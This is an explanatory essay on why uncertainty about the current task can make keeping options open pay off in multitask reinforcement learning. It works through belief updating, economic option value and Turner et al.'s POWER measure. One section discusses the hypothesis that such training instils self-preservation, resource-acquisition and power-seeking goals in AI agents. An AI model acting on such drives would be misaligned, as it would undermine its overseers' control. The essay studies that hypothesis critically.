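# Uncertainty about the current task as a source of option value in multitask training

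## What multitask training rewards, and what it means to know the task

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many early systems learned one job each, such as playing a single board game. In multitask reinforcement learning, one system learns many jobs with a single set of parameters. Developers use this approach for robots, game-playing agents and language models.

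Unlike a system trained on one task, a system trained on many may have to act before its input shows which task it will be scored on, and an irreversible step is risky at that point. Some writers on AI safety suspect that training on many tasks produces a general habit of keeping options open, and that this habit could grow into a drive for power. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what the system can tell about its task, and when.

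### One chore

A household robot might have only one chore, loading the dishwasher. At any moment the robot is in some *state*, which includes its position, what its gripper holds, which plates are dirty, and how much charge is left. It takes an *action*, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper, which leads to a new state, with some randomness because plates slip. It then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step, such as 1 for each plate that lands in the rack and 0 for everything else. The rule for choosing actions is the *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

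A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, puts these pieces together. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, build one from six ingredients: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, the distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state carries everything relevant to what happens next, so that how the robot got there no longer matters. The *return* of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

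$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $H$ is the step at which the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a plate racked immediately adds 1 to the return and a plate racked ten steps later adds about 0.35. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. With one chore and a fully visible state, memory is of no use for this: the current state (plus the clock, if there is a deadline) is enough to pick the best action.

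### Many chores, one average

Now suppose the household may want the dishes loaded, the plants watered or the post fetched. The house works the same way in each case, and only what earns reward changes. Each chore is then a *task*, a reward function $r_w$ that the robot may be scored on. (Much of the literature uses the word more broadly. Corrado and colleagues, for example, also let tasks differ in their starting states and in how the world responds to actions.) Before each episode the trainer draws a task from a *task distribution* $p(w)$, perhaps dishes with probability 0.5, plants with 0.3 and post with 0.2. If $J_w(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on task $w$, the multitask objective is

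$$J(\pi) = \sum_w p(w)\, J_w(\pi).$$

With $k$ equally likely tasks this becomes the plain average $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i J_i$, which Corrado and colleagues describe as the standard objective of the field.

Training on this objective rewards only the average. A change that lowers the robot's return on the post by two points and raises its return on the dishes by one is an improvement, since $0.5 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.1$. Corrado and colleagues object to the average because a policy can reach a high one by excelling on easy tasks while failing on hard ones. Their method aims to shrink the largest shortfall on any single task, and it trains more on the tasks furthest from a target return. Claims about what "multitask training" rewards therefore apply only to training on the average, since a trainer who cared mainly about the worst task would reward something else.

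The objective leaves open what the policy gets to see. An unlabelled policy sees only the state. A labelled policy also sees a *task label*, meaning any input that identifies the task:

$$\text{unlabelled: } \pi(a \mid s) \qquad\qquad \text{labelled: } \pi(a \mid s, w).$$

Corrado and colleagues label the current task with a "one-hot" code, a row of $k$ numbers that are all zero except for a one in that task's position. The coordinates of a goal can also serve as the label, as can a written sentence such as "water the plants".

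Put the robot in a hallway, with the kitchen on its left and the garden on its right. A labelled policy can turn left when the label reads "dishes" and right when it reads "plants". An unlabelled policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s)$ receives the same view of the same hallway in both cases, so it has to use the same action probabilities in both. A labelled policy is really a bundle of separate policies, one per task, and if the network is flexible enough the objective falls apart into separate problems. The best achievable scores are

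$$\text{labelled: } \sum_w p(w)\, \max_{\pi} J_w(\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{unlabelled: } \max_{\pi} \sum_w p(w)\, J_w(\pi).$$

The only difference is the order of the two operations. With a label, the policy can do the best thing for each task and the trainer averages afterwards. Without one, a single way of behaving has to serve the whole average. The unlabelled score can never be higher, because no single policy beats every task's own best. (Real networks only approximate the labelled ideal, since the tasks share parameters and an update that helps one can set back another.)

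### When the chore is hidden

A policy that sees only the current state is the crudest kind of unlabelled policy. A robot with a memory can do better, because its history may contain clues about the task. In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) study a setting where one of $M$ decision processes is drawn at random at the start of each episode, stays fixed until the episode ends, and is never revealed to the agent. In the household version, this is a *hidden task*. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) uses a similar setting, in which the agent repeatedly attempts the same unrevealed task until it solves it.

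The standard way to describe a hidden task is as a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the policy's observation may leave out part of the state. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) write the full state as a pair $(s, w)$, where $s$ is the condition of the house and $w$ is the chore that earns reward. The chore is drawn from $p(w)$ at the start of the episode and stays fixed, and the policy observes only $s$. The robot can therefore see the kitchen perfectly and have no information about whether anyone wants the dishes done.

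The pair $(s, w)$ is Markov but $s$ alone is not, so a good policy now needs memory. It depends on the whole history of states, actions and rewards, $\pi(a_t \mid s_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, s_t)$. The policy can summarize this history with the *belief* $b_t(w)$, the probability of each possible task given the history. Humplik and colleagues show that the best policy can be a function of the current state and the current belief, $\pi(a \mid s, b)$.

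The belief follows Bayes' rule. In Kwon and colleagues' formulation, the first belief weights each task by its prior probability and by how likely the opening state is under that task. Each later step then multiplies in the new evidence:

$$b_{t+1}(w) \;\propto\; b_t(w)\; T_w(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; R_w(r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $T_w$ and $R_w$ are the probabilities of the observed next state and the observed reward under task $w$. If tasks differ only in reward, $T_w$ is the same for all of them and cancels. Moving around the house then gives the robot no evidence about its chore, so it can learn the chore only from rewards or from someone telling it.

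Suppose the robot starts with the probabilities above (0.5 dishes, 0.3 plants, 0.2 post), and the sensor that triggers the reward for racked plates misses one plate in five. The robot racks a plate and receives no reward. The probability of this is 0.2 if the task is dishes and 1 if it is either of the others. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to 1/6 for dishes, 1/2 for plants and 1/3 for post, so dishes goes from the most likely task to the least likely.

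All of this assumes that the policy observes its rewards as they arrive. Humplik and colleagues call conditioning on past rewards a subtle but important extension of the usual setup. A system that receives a single score after its last action gets no evidence from rewards during the episode, so unless it has another source of evidence, its belief about the task does not change.

Once the agent has a belief over tasks, that belief can be added to the state. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a "hyper-state" that combines the ordinary state with the belief. The result is a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process, which is itself an ordinary MDP. This construction is mostly theoretical, because exact beliefs can be computed only in the simplest problems. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides the practical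 substitutes into two families. Black-box methods feed the history to a network and let training determine what it remembers. Task-inference methods estimate the belief explicitly. Humplik and colleagues, for example, train a separate network to predict the task, which is possible because the designer knows the task during training, even though the policy does not. A black-box network may also come to behave as if it tracked a belief, even if no part of it was designed to store one.

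On this account, a policy knows its task when its inputs support only one, which requires no understanding. The easy case is a label supplied at the start, which Kwon and colleagues point out turns the problem back into a fully observed one. Other inputs can also identify the task. If the household asks for the dishes only when the kitchen is dirty, a glance at the kitchen may be enough. Some instructions leave the task uncertain. "Tidy up a bit", for example, leaves the belief spread over several chores. *Disclosure* is the moment at which the policy learns which task it faces. It can come at the first step, halfway through when the owner shouts from upstairs, or never.

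### The claim about open options

An "option" here has the economist's meaning of a possibility that one may take up later but need not. The robot in the hallway has all three chores open to it. If it goes out to the garden and the door locks behind it, it can no longer do the dishes, so stepping through that door was a *commitment*. Reinforcement learning also uses "options" for multi-step courses of action, which is not the sense meant by "keeping options open". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the word in this second sense when describing how one planning agent works.

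Training on many tasks may teach a policy a general habit of keeping options open. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selection among "cognitive patterns", computations inside a system that influence its actions, and counts a pattern as influential when it shifts those actions substantially and in many contexts. A tendency to stay near the hallway, keep the battery full and avoid doors that lock might help with every chore, so training would have many more occasions to strengthen it than a routine for racking plates, which helps with only one.

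Richard Ngo gave an early statement of the broader idea in the post *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*. Ngo predicts that agents trained in sufficiently rich environments, on a sufficiently difficult objective, will develop final goals of self-preservation, of acquiring resources and knowledge, and of gaining power. Training can favour these goals because agents that have them score better, even if the agents never work out that the goals are useful. Ngo cautions that training environments differ from the real world and may encourage quite different goals, and that the training algorithm searches locally, so it is unlikely to instil behaviour that an agent would rarely stumble on. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists knowledge, power and resources among the goals that training on diverse tasks might produce. It also includes a serious objection, which is that the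 goals the developers intended would earn high reward during training too, so training might settle on one of those instead.

The *instrumental convergence thesis*, the idea that some subgoals help with almost any final goal, links keeping options open to seeking power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so keeping options open is almost by definition a form of power-seeking. Researchers disagree about how alarming this is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important element of truth in the thesis, but concludes that it leaves many of an agent's choices unranked and so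 does not predict them. For language models, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, focus the question on reinforcement learning, which they describe as the first stage after pretraining that directly optimises behaviour against an objective. They also caution that power-seeking reasoning in a model's output does not establish that the model has a matching goal.

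Much of this literature conflates two reasons for the same behaviour, only one of which depends on the policy being uncertain about its task. Charging the battery helps with the dishes, the plants and the post individually, so a robot has reason to do it even when its task is clearly labelled. But a robot that has already heard "dishes" gains nothing from waiting in the hallway to stay within reach of the garden. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a goal of acquiring resources could be "consistently reinforced" because many real-world tasks require resources. Like the case for charging the battery, this argument doesn't require uncertainty. Turner and colleagues likewise say that their results do not depend on uncertainty about the reward function. So neither argument is evidence that a policy learns anything from uncertainty about the task.

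The hallway argument applies only when the task is hidden as the robot acts and disclosed while there is still time to use the information. If the robot is told its task at the first step, it no longer has this reason to wait, though it still has reason to charge its battery. If the task is never disclosed, waiting is pointless because the robot will know no more later than it does now. Training strengthens behaviour in the conditions where it was rewarded, but a policy that learned to linger in hallways while its task was hidden might keep lingering even after it starts being told what to do.

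## When keeping options open pays: a worked example

A robot in the yard of a house is carrying a toolbox that someone in one of four rooms wants. Each room has its own outside door, which locks behind the robot when it enters. Delivering the toolbox to the right room gives a reward of 1, and delivering it to any other room gives 0. There are therefore four equally likely tasks, one per room.

The robot has two other choices. It can go through the front door into a hall, with a penalty of 0.1 for the detour, and reach any of the rooms on its next step. Or it can leave the toolbox on a shelf in the porch, which is a minor inconvenience for everyone and earns a reward of 0.4 on every task. The robot can also reach the shelf from the hall.

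The robot's best first step depends on when it learns which room is correct. If it learns at the start, it should go straight to that room and earn 1, since a detour through the hall would lose it 0.1. If it learns after its first step, it should step into the hall, then enter the correct room and earn 0.9. Picking a room immediately would be right one time in four and earn 0.25 on average, so the best immediate commitment is the shelf, which earns 0.4, or 0.5 less than the hall. If the robot never learns which room is correct, it should go straight to the shelf, because the best it can do from the hall is walk back to the shelf and earn 0.3.

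| First move | Told at the start | Told after the first step | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a room | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shelf | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hall minus best alternative | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

When the robot knows which of the four tasks it has, the direct door scores 0.1 more than the hall. If it has to guess, a correct guess still scores 1, but three guesses in four are wrong. Reinforcement learning favours the route with the higher average score, so it favours the hall when the task is unknown.

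### The value of knowing the task

The 0.5 comes from a more general quantity. Let $x$ stand for a place where the toolbox can end up (one of the rooms, or the shelf) and $r_w(x)$ for what that place pays on task $w$. The *value of knowing the task* is the average of the per-task maxima minus the maximum of the average:

$$K = \sum_w p(w)\,\max_x r_w(x) \;-\; \max_x \sum_w p(w)\, r_w(x).$$

The first term is 1, because a robot that knows its task always picks the right room. The second is 0.4, the shelf's average score, which is the highest of any place. So $K = 0.6$. For a single choice, $K$ is the gap between the best labelled score and the best unlabelled score, and it is zero when one place is best on every task.

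A robot that is told its task in the hall can still reach every place, so it receives all of $K$ minus the penalty for the detour, or $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. The detour would be worth taking with any penalty below 0.6.

### Three conditions

Choosing the hall helps the robot only if it is uncertain about its current task, its commitments are hard to undo, and it learns the task in time to act on it. The OECD lists much the same conditions in its treatment of cost–benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. All three are matters of degree, and the example assigns each a number.

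Suppose the robot gives the kitchen a probability of $b$ and splits the rest evenly among the other rooms. Going straight to the kitchen then earns $b$ on average, while going to the hall (with disclosure after the first step) still earns 0.9. The hall is therefore the better choice until $b$ reaches 0.9, even if the robot is fairly confident in the kitchen. An instruction that is only sometimes right could put $b$ anywhere below that threshold.

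Now suppose the doors don't lock, and leaving a wrong room reduces the robot's reward by $x$. A robot that guesses, hears the answer and moves if it was wrong earns $1 - 0.75x$ on average. This is more than it would earn by waiting in the hall if $x$ is below about 0.13. In that case the robot should enter a room right away, because it can still move to any other room.

Disclosure doesn't have to be certain. If the robot will hear its task after the first step with probability $q$, and otherwise never, the hall earns $0.3 + 0.6q$. That is more than the shelf once $q$ passes one in six. (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a version for longer episodes, where the true reward arrives at some later step.)

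The value of the detour also depends on how much the robot learns. If it learns only which pair of rooms contains the right one, it can guess between them and average 0.5. The detour reduces this to 0.4, the same as the shelf's reward. If it learns only one room to rule out, each remaining room has a one in three chance of being right, and the shelf is still the best choice. This news is worth nothing because it changes the robot's beliefs without changing its best action, so going to the hall yields 0.3, the same as with no news.

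### Compromise and information-seeking

People use "hedging" for several behaviours that are distinct in the four-room example. The shelf is a compromise that yields 0.4 whether or not the robot ever learns its task. Choosing a room at random is also sometimes called hedging, but here it yields 0.25 on average, the same as always choosing the kitchen.

A good compromise reduces the value of keeping options open. Without the shelf, the best commitment would be a blind guess, worth 0.25, and the gain from going to the hall would rise from 0.5 to 0.65. If the shelf gave a reward of 0.95, the robot should use it even if disclosure were certain to come one step later. Compromising and keeping options open can look alike, since in both cases the robot avoids all four rooms on its first move. An experimenter could tell them apart by removing the prospect of disclosure. A policy that was keeping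 its options open for good reason should then stop going to the hall, while a policy that was compromising would not need to change.

Information-seeking is harder to separate from keeping options open. In the example, someone tells the robot its task after the first step, just as clearly wherever it is, and standing in the hall only lets the robot still use that information. Suppose instead that nobody volunteers anything, but the robot can ring the bell and ask before it moves, which lowers its score by 0.1. It then goes straight to the right room without entering the hall and earns 0.9, the same score as before. This robot gave up reward to learn its task, whereas the robot in the hall did so to stay flexible until someone told it.

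The two motives can easily mix. If the robot can hear the announcement only from the hall, going there serves both. An experiment on option value should therefore deliver the announcement wherever the robot is. Otherwise, the experimenters can't tell which motive they have measured.

### Irreversible choices

Economists worked out much of this in the 1970s, mostly in studies of land use. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A common shortcut in such decisions is to replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then choose the best plan. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often, and called this the *irreversibility effect*.

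A robot could make the same error if it replaced its four possible reward functions with their average. Each of the four rooms would then be worth 0.25 and the shelf 0.4, so the hall would look like a waste, and the robot would put the toolbox on the shelf and forgo 0.5. Henry's result holds even for a risk-neutral decision-maker, one who cares only about the average outcome. This matters for reinforcement learning because the standard objective is itself an average, so a policy can benefit from the hall without being averse to risk.

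Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with a similar complaint, that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probability as certain. Their model concerns the development of a natural area, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate it in a simple form with two periods. Development is irreversible and brings a known benefit in the first period and an uncertain one in the second.

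Suppose building now brings 1 in the first period, and in the second period a built-up valley is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Building now is worth $1 + 6 - 4 = 3$ on average. A planner who expects to learn nothing more would build now, because waiting is worth only 2, the average value of building in the second period. But if the planner will know which case holds by the second period, waiting is better. It is worth 6, because the planner can build in the good case and leave the valley alone in the bad one.

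Arrow and Fisher's *quasi-option value* is the value of waiting with the news minus the value of waiting without it. For the planner it is $6 - 2 = 4$, and in the four rooms it is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. It is never negative, but the net advantage of waiting over committing can be. Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to correct another economist, Freeman, who had confused the two. If building now brought 5 in the first period instead of 1, it would be worth 7 in total, more than the 6 from waiting, so the planner should build now even though the quasi-option value would still be 4. Arrow and Fisher had themselves said that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs in the usual way. So a positive quasi-option value in a training environment isn't enough to predict that a policy trained there will wait. The option value in the table above (0.5) already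 subtracts the cost of waiting, and it is the number that matters for training.

In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the whole decision problem. In the four-room example, news after the first step raises the best achievable score from 0.4 to 0.9, so the value of information in the whole problem is 0.5. Hanemann adds that some of these conclusions need modifying when development can be partial instead of all or nothing.

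### When better news favours commitment

In all these cases, the information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with *dependent learning*, where the commitment itself produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to learn whether a formation holds commercial quantities of oil. The prospect of learning is then a reason to make some of the irreversible commitment now rather than to wait. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are uncommon in environmental policy, since researchers can usually study a forest's plants without clearing the forest.

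They may be more common in reinforcement learning. If nobody tells the robot its task, it has to try a room to find out whether that room is the right one, and it learns nothing by standing in the hall. Waiting in the hall helps only if someone else will supply the information.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how far the irreversibility effect extends when learning is independent. In Epstein's general problem, someone makes a choice, receives some news about an uncertain future, and then chooses again. Epstein compares two versions that differ only in how informative the news will be. ("More informative" has a strict meaning here: everyone who might use the news would do at least as well with it, whatever their aims.)

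When the first choice is all or nothing, as it is with the locked doors, the effect always holds. If waiting is best when the coming news is uninformative, it is still best when the news is more informative. Someone who has committed can't use the news, so more informative news doesn't change the value of committing and can only raise the value of waiting.

When the choice is how much to commit, the prospect of better information doesn't always favour committing less now. It does for one of Epstein's planners, who decides how much farmland to pave for highways and paves less now if better information is coming. A firm that can order equipment cheaply today or at a higher price later also orders less today. Epstein's results are less clear for a saver who must decide how much to spend before learning more about the return on savings. Saving seems like the flexible choice because spent money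 is gone, but better information has two opposing effects on it. It gives the saver a reason to carry more money forward and take advantage of the information. It also makes any given amount of savings go further, so the saver can worry less about the future and spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value. Better information increases saving if this measure is below 1, reduces it if above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1. Epstein finds a similar ambiguity for a firm that must buy capital before it knows the price of its product but can hire labour later.

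*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more optimistic, arguing that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. It too finds that the effect fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The effect holds whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The four rooms clearly meet this condition, because the news is worth 0.6 to a robot in the hall and nothing to a robot behind a locked door.

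A battery, however, is more like the saver's wealth than like a locked door. Suppose a robot can use some charge now on work that earns a little reward on every task, and keep the rest until it learns which task it has. It will waste less once it knows the task, so each unit of charge it kept will go further. If the reward from extra work flattens out quickly enough, the robot should therefore keep less charge and use more now. The four-room result supports a prediction about closing doors, but a prediction about hoarding resources would need a separate argument.

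Sometimes no choice is clearly the flexible one. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, gives the example of climate policy. Money sunk into cutting emissions is wasted if warming turns out to be mild, but the gases emitted in the meantime remain if it turns out to be severe. Fisher describes a model by the economist Kolstad in which these two irreversibilities can push today's emissions in opposite directions. In a later simulation by Kolstad, only the sunk investment made a significant difference. The irreversibility of emissions didn't matter because no scenario gave anyone a reason to emit a negative amount later to make up for emitting too much now. A robot can also lose options by waiting, for example if its battery drains in the hall or someone locks the study at six, so staying put can be partly a commitment.

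### Preference for flexibility

All of these models start with uncertainty and derive behaviour from it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started with behaviour instead. The paper considers people who choose between menus, which are sets of options from which they will later pick one. These people regard a menu as at least as good as any part of it, and may regard two menus combined as strictly better than either alone.

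This second feature would be odd for someone with a single fixed aim, who would value a menu at the value of its best item and so gain nothing from combining two menus beyond the value of the better one. But if the robot will learn its task before picking, a menu with only the kitchen is worth 0.25, one with only the shelf is worth 0.4, and one with both is worth $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.55$, because the robot will take the kitchen when the kitchen is right and the shelf when it isn't. Kreps proved that people who choose between menus in this way act *as if* they were uncertain about their own future tastes. For a policy with a hidden task, the task it turns out to have plays the role of the future taste.

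A trained policy that reliably goes where more rooms are within reach may fit Kreps's description perfectly, but the theorem doesn't establish whether anything inside the policy tracks a set of possible tasks. The policy might simply have learned to go to halls. Kreps's model also doesn't determine a unique set of future tastes. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) obtains uniqueness results by giving the chooser a richer set of alternatives. A few observed choices between halls and rooms would be far less than those results require.

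Dekel and colleagues also allow for agents who prefer commitment in some contingencies, so that a larger menu can be worse. A larger menu could also be worse for a half-trained policy, simply because it chooses badly. Suppose the robot goes to the hall, hears "study", and enters one of the four rooms at random because it hasn't yet learned what the word means. Its average reward is 0.15, far less than it would have received at the shelf. If its only mistake is to enter wrong rooms, it has to choose the right room more than half the time for the hall to be better than the shelf. Training could therefore push a policy away from the hall before it has learned to use what it hears there, even though the best policy goes to the hall every time.

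### Waiting while evidence accumulates

In the four-room example, disclosure happens all at once. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study a choice in which evidence arrives gradually. Their decision-maker starts between a reward of known value $K_2$ at the lower end and a reward of unknown value at the upper end. It gets a noisy observation of the unknown reward at fixed times, and meanwhile incurs penalties for both time and movement. It can stop at either end and collect the reward there.

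After $j$ observations, let $\mu_j$ be its estimate of the unknown reward. The most that one further observation can add to the expected reward is

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu_{j+1}, K_2) \mid \mu_j\big] - \max(\mu_j, K_2).$$

This is the value of knowing the task, but with one more noisy observation instead of full disclosure. It is largest when the two rewards seem equally good, where it equals $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi j(j+1)}$, with $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $j$ the number of observations so far. Since this value shrinks with every observation, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile if the penalty for waiting for the next observation exceeds the penalty for going straight to a reward. In one worked case, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the second observation is worth at most 0.14 and the ninth at most 0.024. The penalty is 0.05 for waiting for each new observation and at most about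 0.025 for going straight to a reward. Wang and colleagues show that no observation after the eighth can affect the best plan in this case.

They also computed optimal behaviour numerically, under two quite different rules for how the decision-maker moves. Under both, delay was most common when the rewards were hard to tell apart and waiting had little downside. These are calculated optima, so they indicate what training would reward, but not what a trained policy would learn. They do suggest that a decision-maker can move while keeping its options open. In one example, the second observation favoured the known reward, and the decision-maker began drifting towards it while still delaying the decision.

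In another experiment, observations became clearer closer to the unknown reward. From some starting points, the best plan was to move towards the unknown reward, even though the known one currently looked better and the move made it harder to turn back. The information gained from a clearer view was worth more than the flexibility lost.

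## How the timing of disclosure sets the weight on open options

The robot in the four-room example learns its task after one step or not at all. Usually the timing is less certain. An Uber driver between fares doesn't know when the next request will come or where the passenger will want to go, and the staff of an empty restaurant don't know what their first customer will order. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues use both examples to introduce a model of an agent that learns its true reward function at a random later step. They derive how the agent should behave until then, and so how much present reward it should give up to keep its options open.

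They call the model a *delayed specification assistance game*. In an assistance game, a person knows the reward function and a robot tries to earn reward without knowing that function. In this version, the robot starts out knowing only the task distribution, and the person announces the complete reward function at a random step $\tau$. Before then, the robot learns nothing about its task, and its actions never affect when the announcement comes. It observes everything else perfectly, and its reward at each step depends only on its current state.

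Because the robot can't affect what it learns or when, it has no reason to seek information. After the announcement, it knows its task and should follow the best policy for it. That leaves its behaviour before the announcement, which Turner and colleagues call the *prefix policy* and which has to be the same for every task.

### Average optimal value and POWER

Let $V^*_w(s)$ be the best expected return the robot can get on task $w$ when it starts from state $s$. The *average optimal value* of the state is

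$$\bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[V^*_w(s)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the task distribution. The maximum comes first and the average second, as in the labelled score, so $\bar V(s)$ is what the state is worth to a robot that learns its task on arriving there.

Average optimal value has two drawbacks as a measure of what the robot can still do. It includes the reward for being in $s$ now, which no later choice can change, and it usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues correct for both and call the result POWER:

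$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[V^*_w(s) - r_w(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $r_w(s)$ removes the present reward. Dividing by $\gamma$ undoes the extra discount on the remaining rewards, which start one step later. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns a return into a reward per step, because a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the robot can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

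To apply this to the four rooms, suppose the robot receives a reward at every step, instead of once, based on where the toolbox is. The reward per step is 1 if the toolbox is in the right room, 0 if it is in a wrong one, 0.4 if it is on the shelf, and 0 while the robot holds it in the hall. Once the robot puts the toolbox in a room or on the shelf, it can't move it again. The robot starts in the hall, so it needs no detour, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

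| Position | Average reward per step | Average optimal value | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Shelf | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Any one room | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The hall's POWER exceeds the shelf's by 0.6, which is the value of knowing the task from the original example.

POWER depends on the task distribution. If every task required the toolbox in the kitchen, the kitchen would have a POWER of 1 despite its locked door. POWER also changes little when the robot makes a move it can easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot loses at most 0.01 POWER by making such a move.

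POWER is not the same as option value, though, because anything that helps with every task, such as a full battery, raises it too. (Turner and colleagues also prove that most reward functions favour high-POWER states even when the agent knows its reward, which is a separate result.)

### Before and after the announcement

Theorem 2.7, the main result on delayed disclosure, splits the robot's expected return into what it collects before the announcement and what it can still achieve afterwards.

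First, fix the step $\tau$ at which the announcement comes. Up to then the robot collects whatever its path happens to earn on task $w$, and from then on it does as well as anyone could from where it stands:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^i\, r_w(s_i) \;+\; \gamma^\tau\, V^*_w(s_\tau).$$

Second, we average over tasks. The path up to step $\tau$ is the same for every task, so each $r_w(s_i)$ averages to $\bar r(s_i)$, the state's average reward, and $V^*_w(s_\tau)$ averages to $\bar V(s_\tau)$.

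Third, rearrange the definition of POWER to get

$$(1-\gamma)\,\bar V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\bar r(s) + \gamma\,\text{POWER}(s).$$

Multiplying the averaged return by $1-\gamma$, substituting this, and averaging over the random path and the random date gives the theorem:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G] \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau}\gamma^i\,\bar r(s_i)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_\tau)\big].$$

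The expected return per step is the average reward collected up to disclosure plus the discounted POWER of the state the robot occupies at disclosure. The sum runs to $\tau$ rather than $\tau-1$ because POWER excludes the current state's reward.

In the labelled case, disclosure is certain at step 0, so the robot never uses the prefix policy and both terms depend only on the starting state. As disclosure is delayed indefinitely, $\gamma^{\tau+1}$ shrinks to zero and only average reward remains, as for an unlabelled policy that gets no other evidence about its task.

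The second limit requires $\gamma$ below 1. If the robot cares only about its long-run average reward ($\gamma = 1$), the first term vanishes for any finite date, and the best prefix policy maximises POWER at disclosure. Such a robot would wait in the hall for a thousand years if an announcement were sure to follow. The robot should also consider only POWER if every state has the same average reward, since all paths then earn the same before the announcement, and only average reward if every state has the same POWER.

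Suppose the robot in the hall knows that the announcement will come at step $\tau$. Waiting there until then earns it $0.9^{\tau+1} \times 1$ per step. Going straight to the shelf earns 0.36, which is 0.4 discounted by one step. Waiting is better if the announcement comes at step 8 or earlier, but not if it comes at step 9, because waiting earns about 0.39 for step 8 and about 0.35 for step 9.

### A constant chance of disclosure

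A robot that knows only the average delay needs a distribution over announcement dates. Turner and colleagues recommend the geometric distribution, in which the announcement comes with the same probability $p$ at every step from the first onwards. Of all distributions with the same average delay, $1/p$, it has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond that average. It is also memoryless, meaning that however long the robot has waited, the remaining delay has the same distribution as at the start. The best prefix policy therefore need not depend on the time.

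Let $W(s)$ be the best expected return from $s$ while the task is still hidden. The robot collects the average reward of $s$ and moves to some next state $s'$, where it either hears its task or doesn't:

$$W(s) = \bar r(s) + \gamma\,\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,p\,\bar V(s') + (1-p)\,W(s')\,\big].$$

Following any one path forward, the robot is still uninformed after $i$ steps with probability $(1-p)^i$. For $i \geq 1$, the state it reaches at step $i$ therefore contributes

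$$\big((1-p)\gamma\big)^i\,\bar r(s_i) + (1-p)^{i-1}p\,\gamma^i\,\bar V(s_i) \;=\; \frac{\big((1-p)\gamma\big)^i}{1-p}\,\Big[(1-p)\,\bar r(s_i) + p\,\bar V(s_i)\Big].$$

The factor $1/(1-p)$ is the same for every policy. This gives Theorem 2.9: the best prefix policy is the best policy for an ordinary MDP with reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar r(s) + p\,\bar V(s)$$

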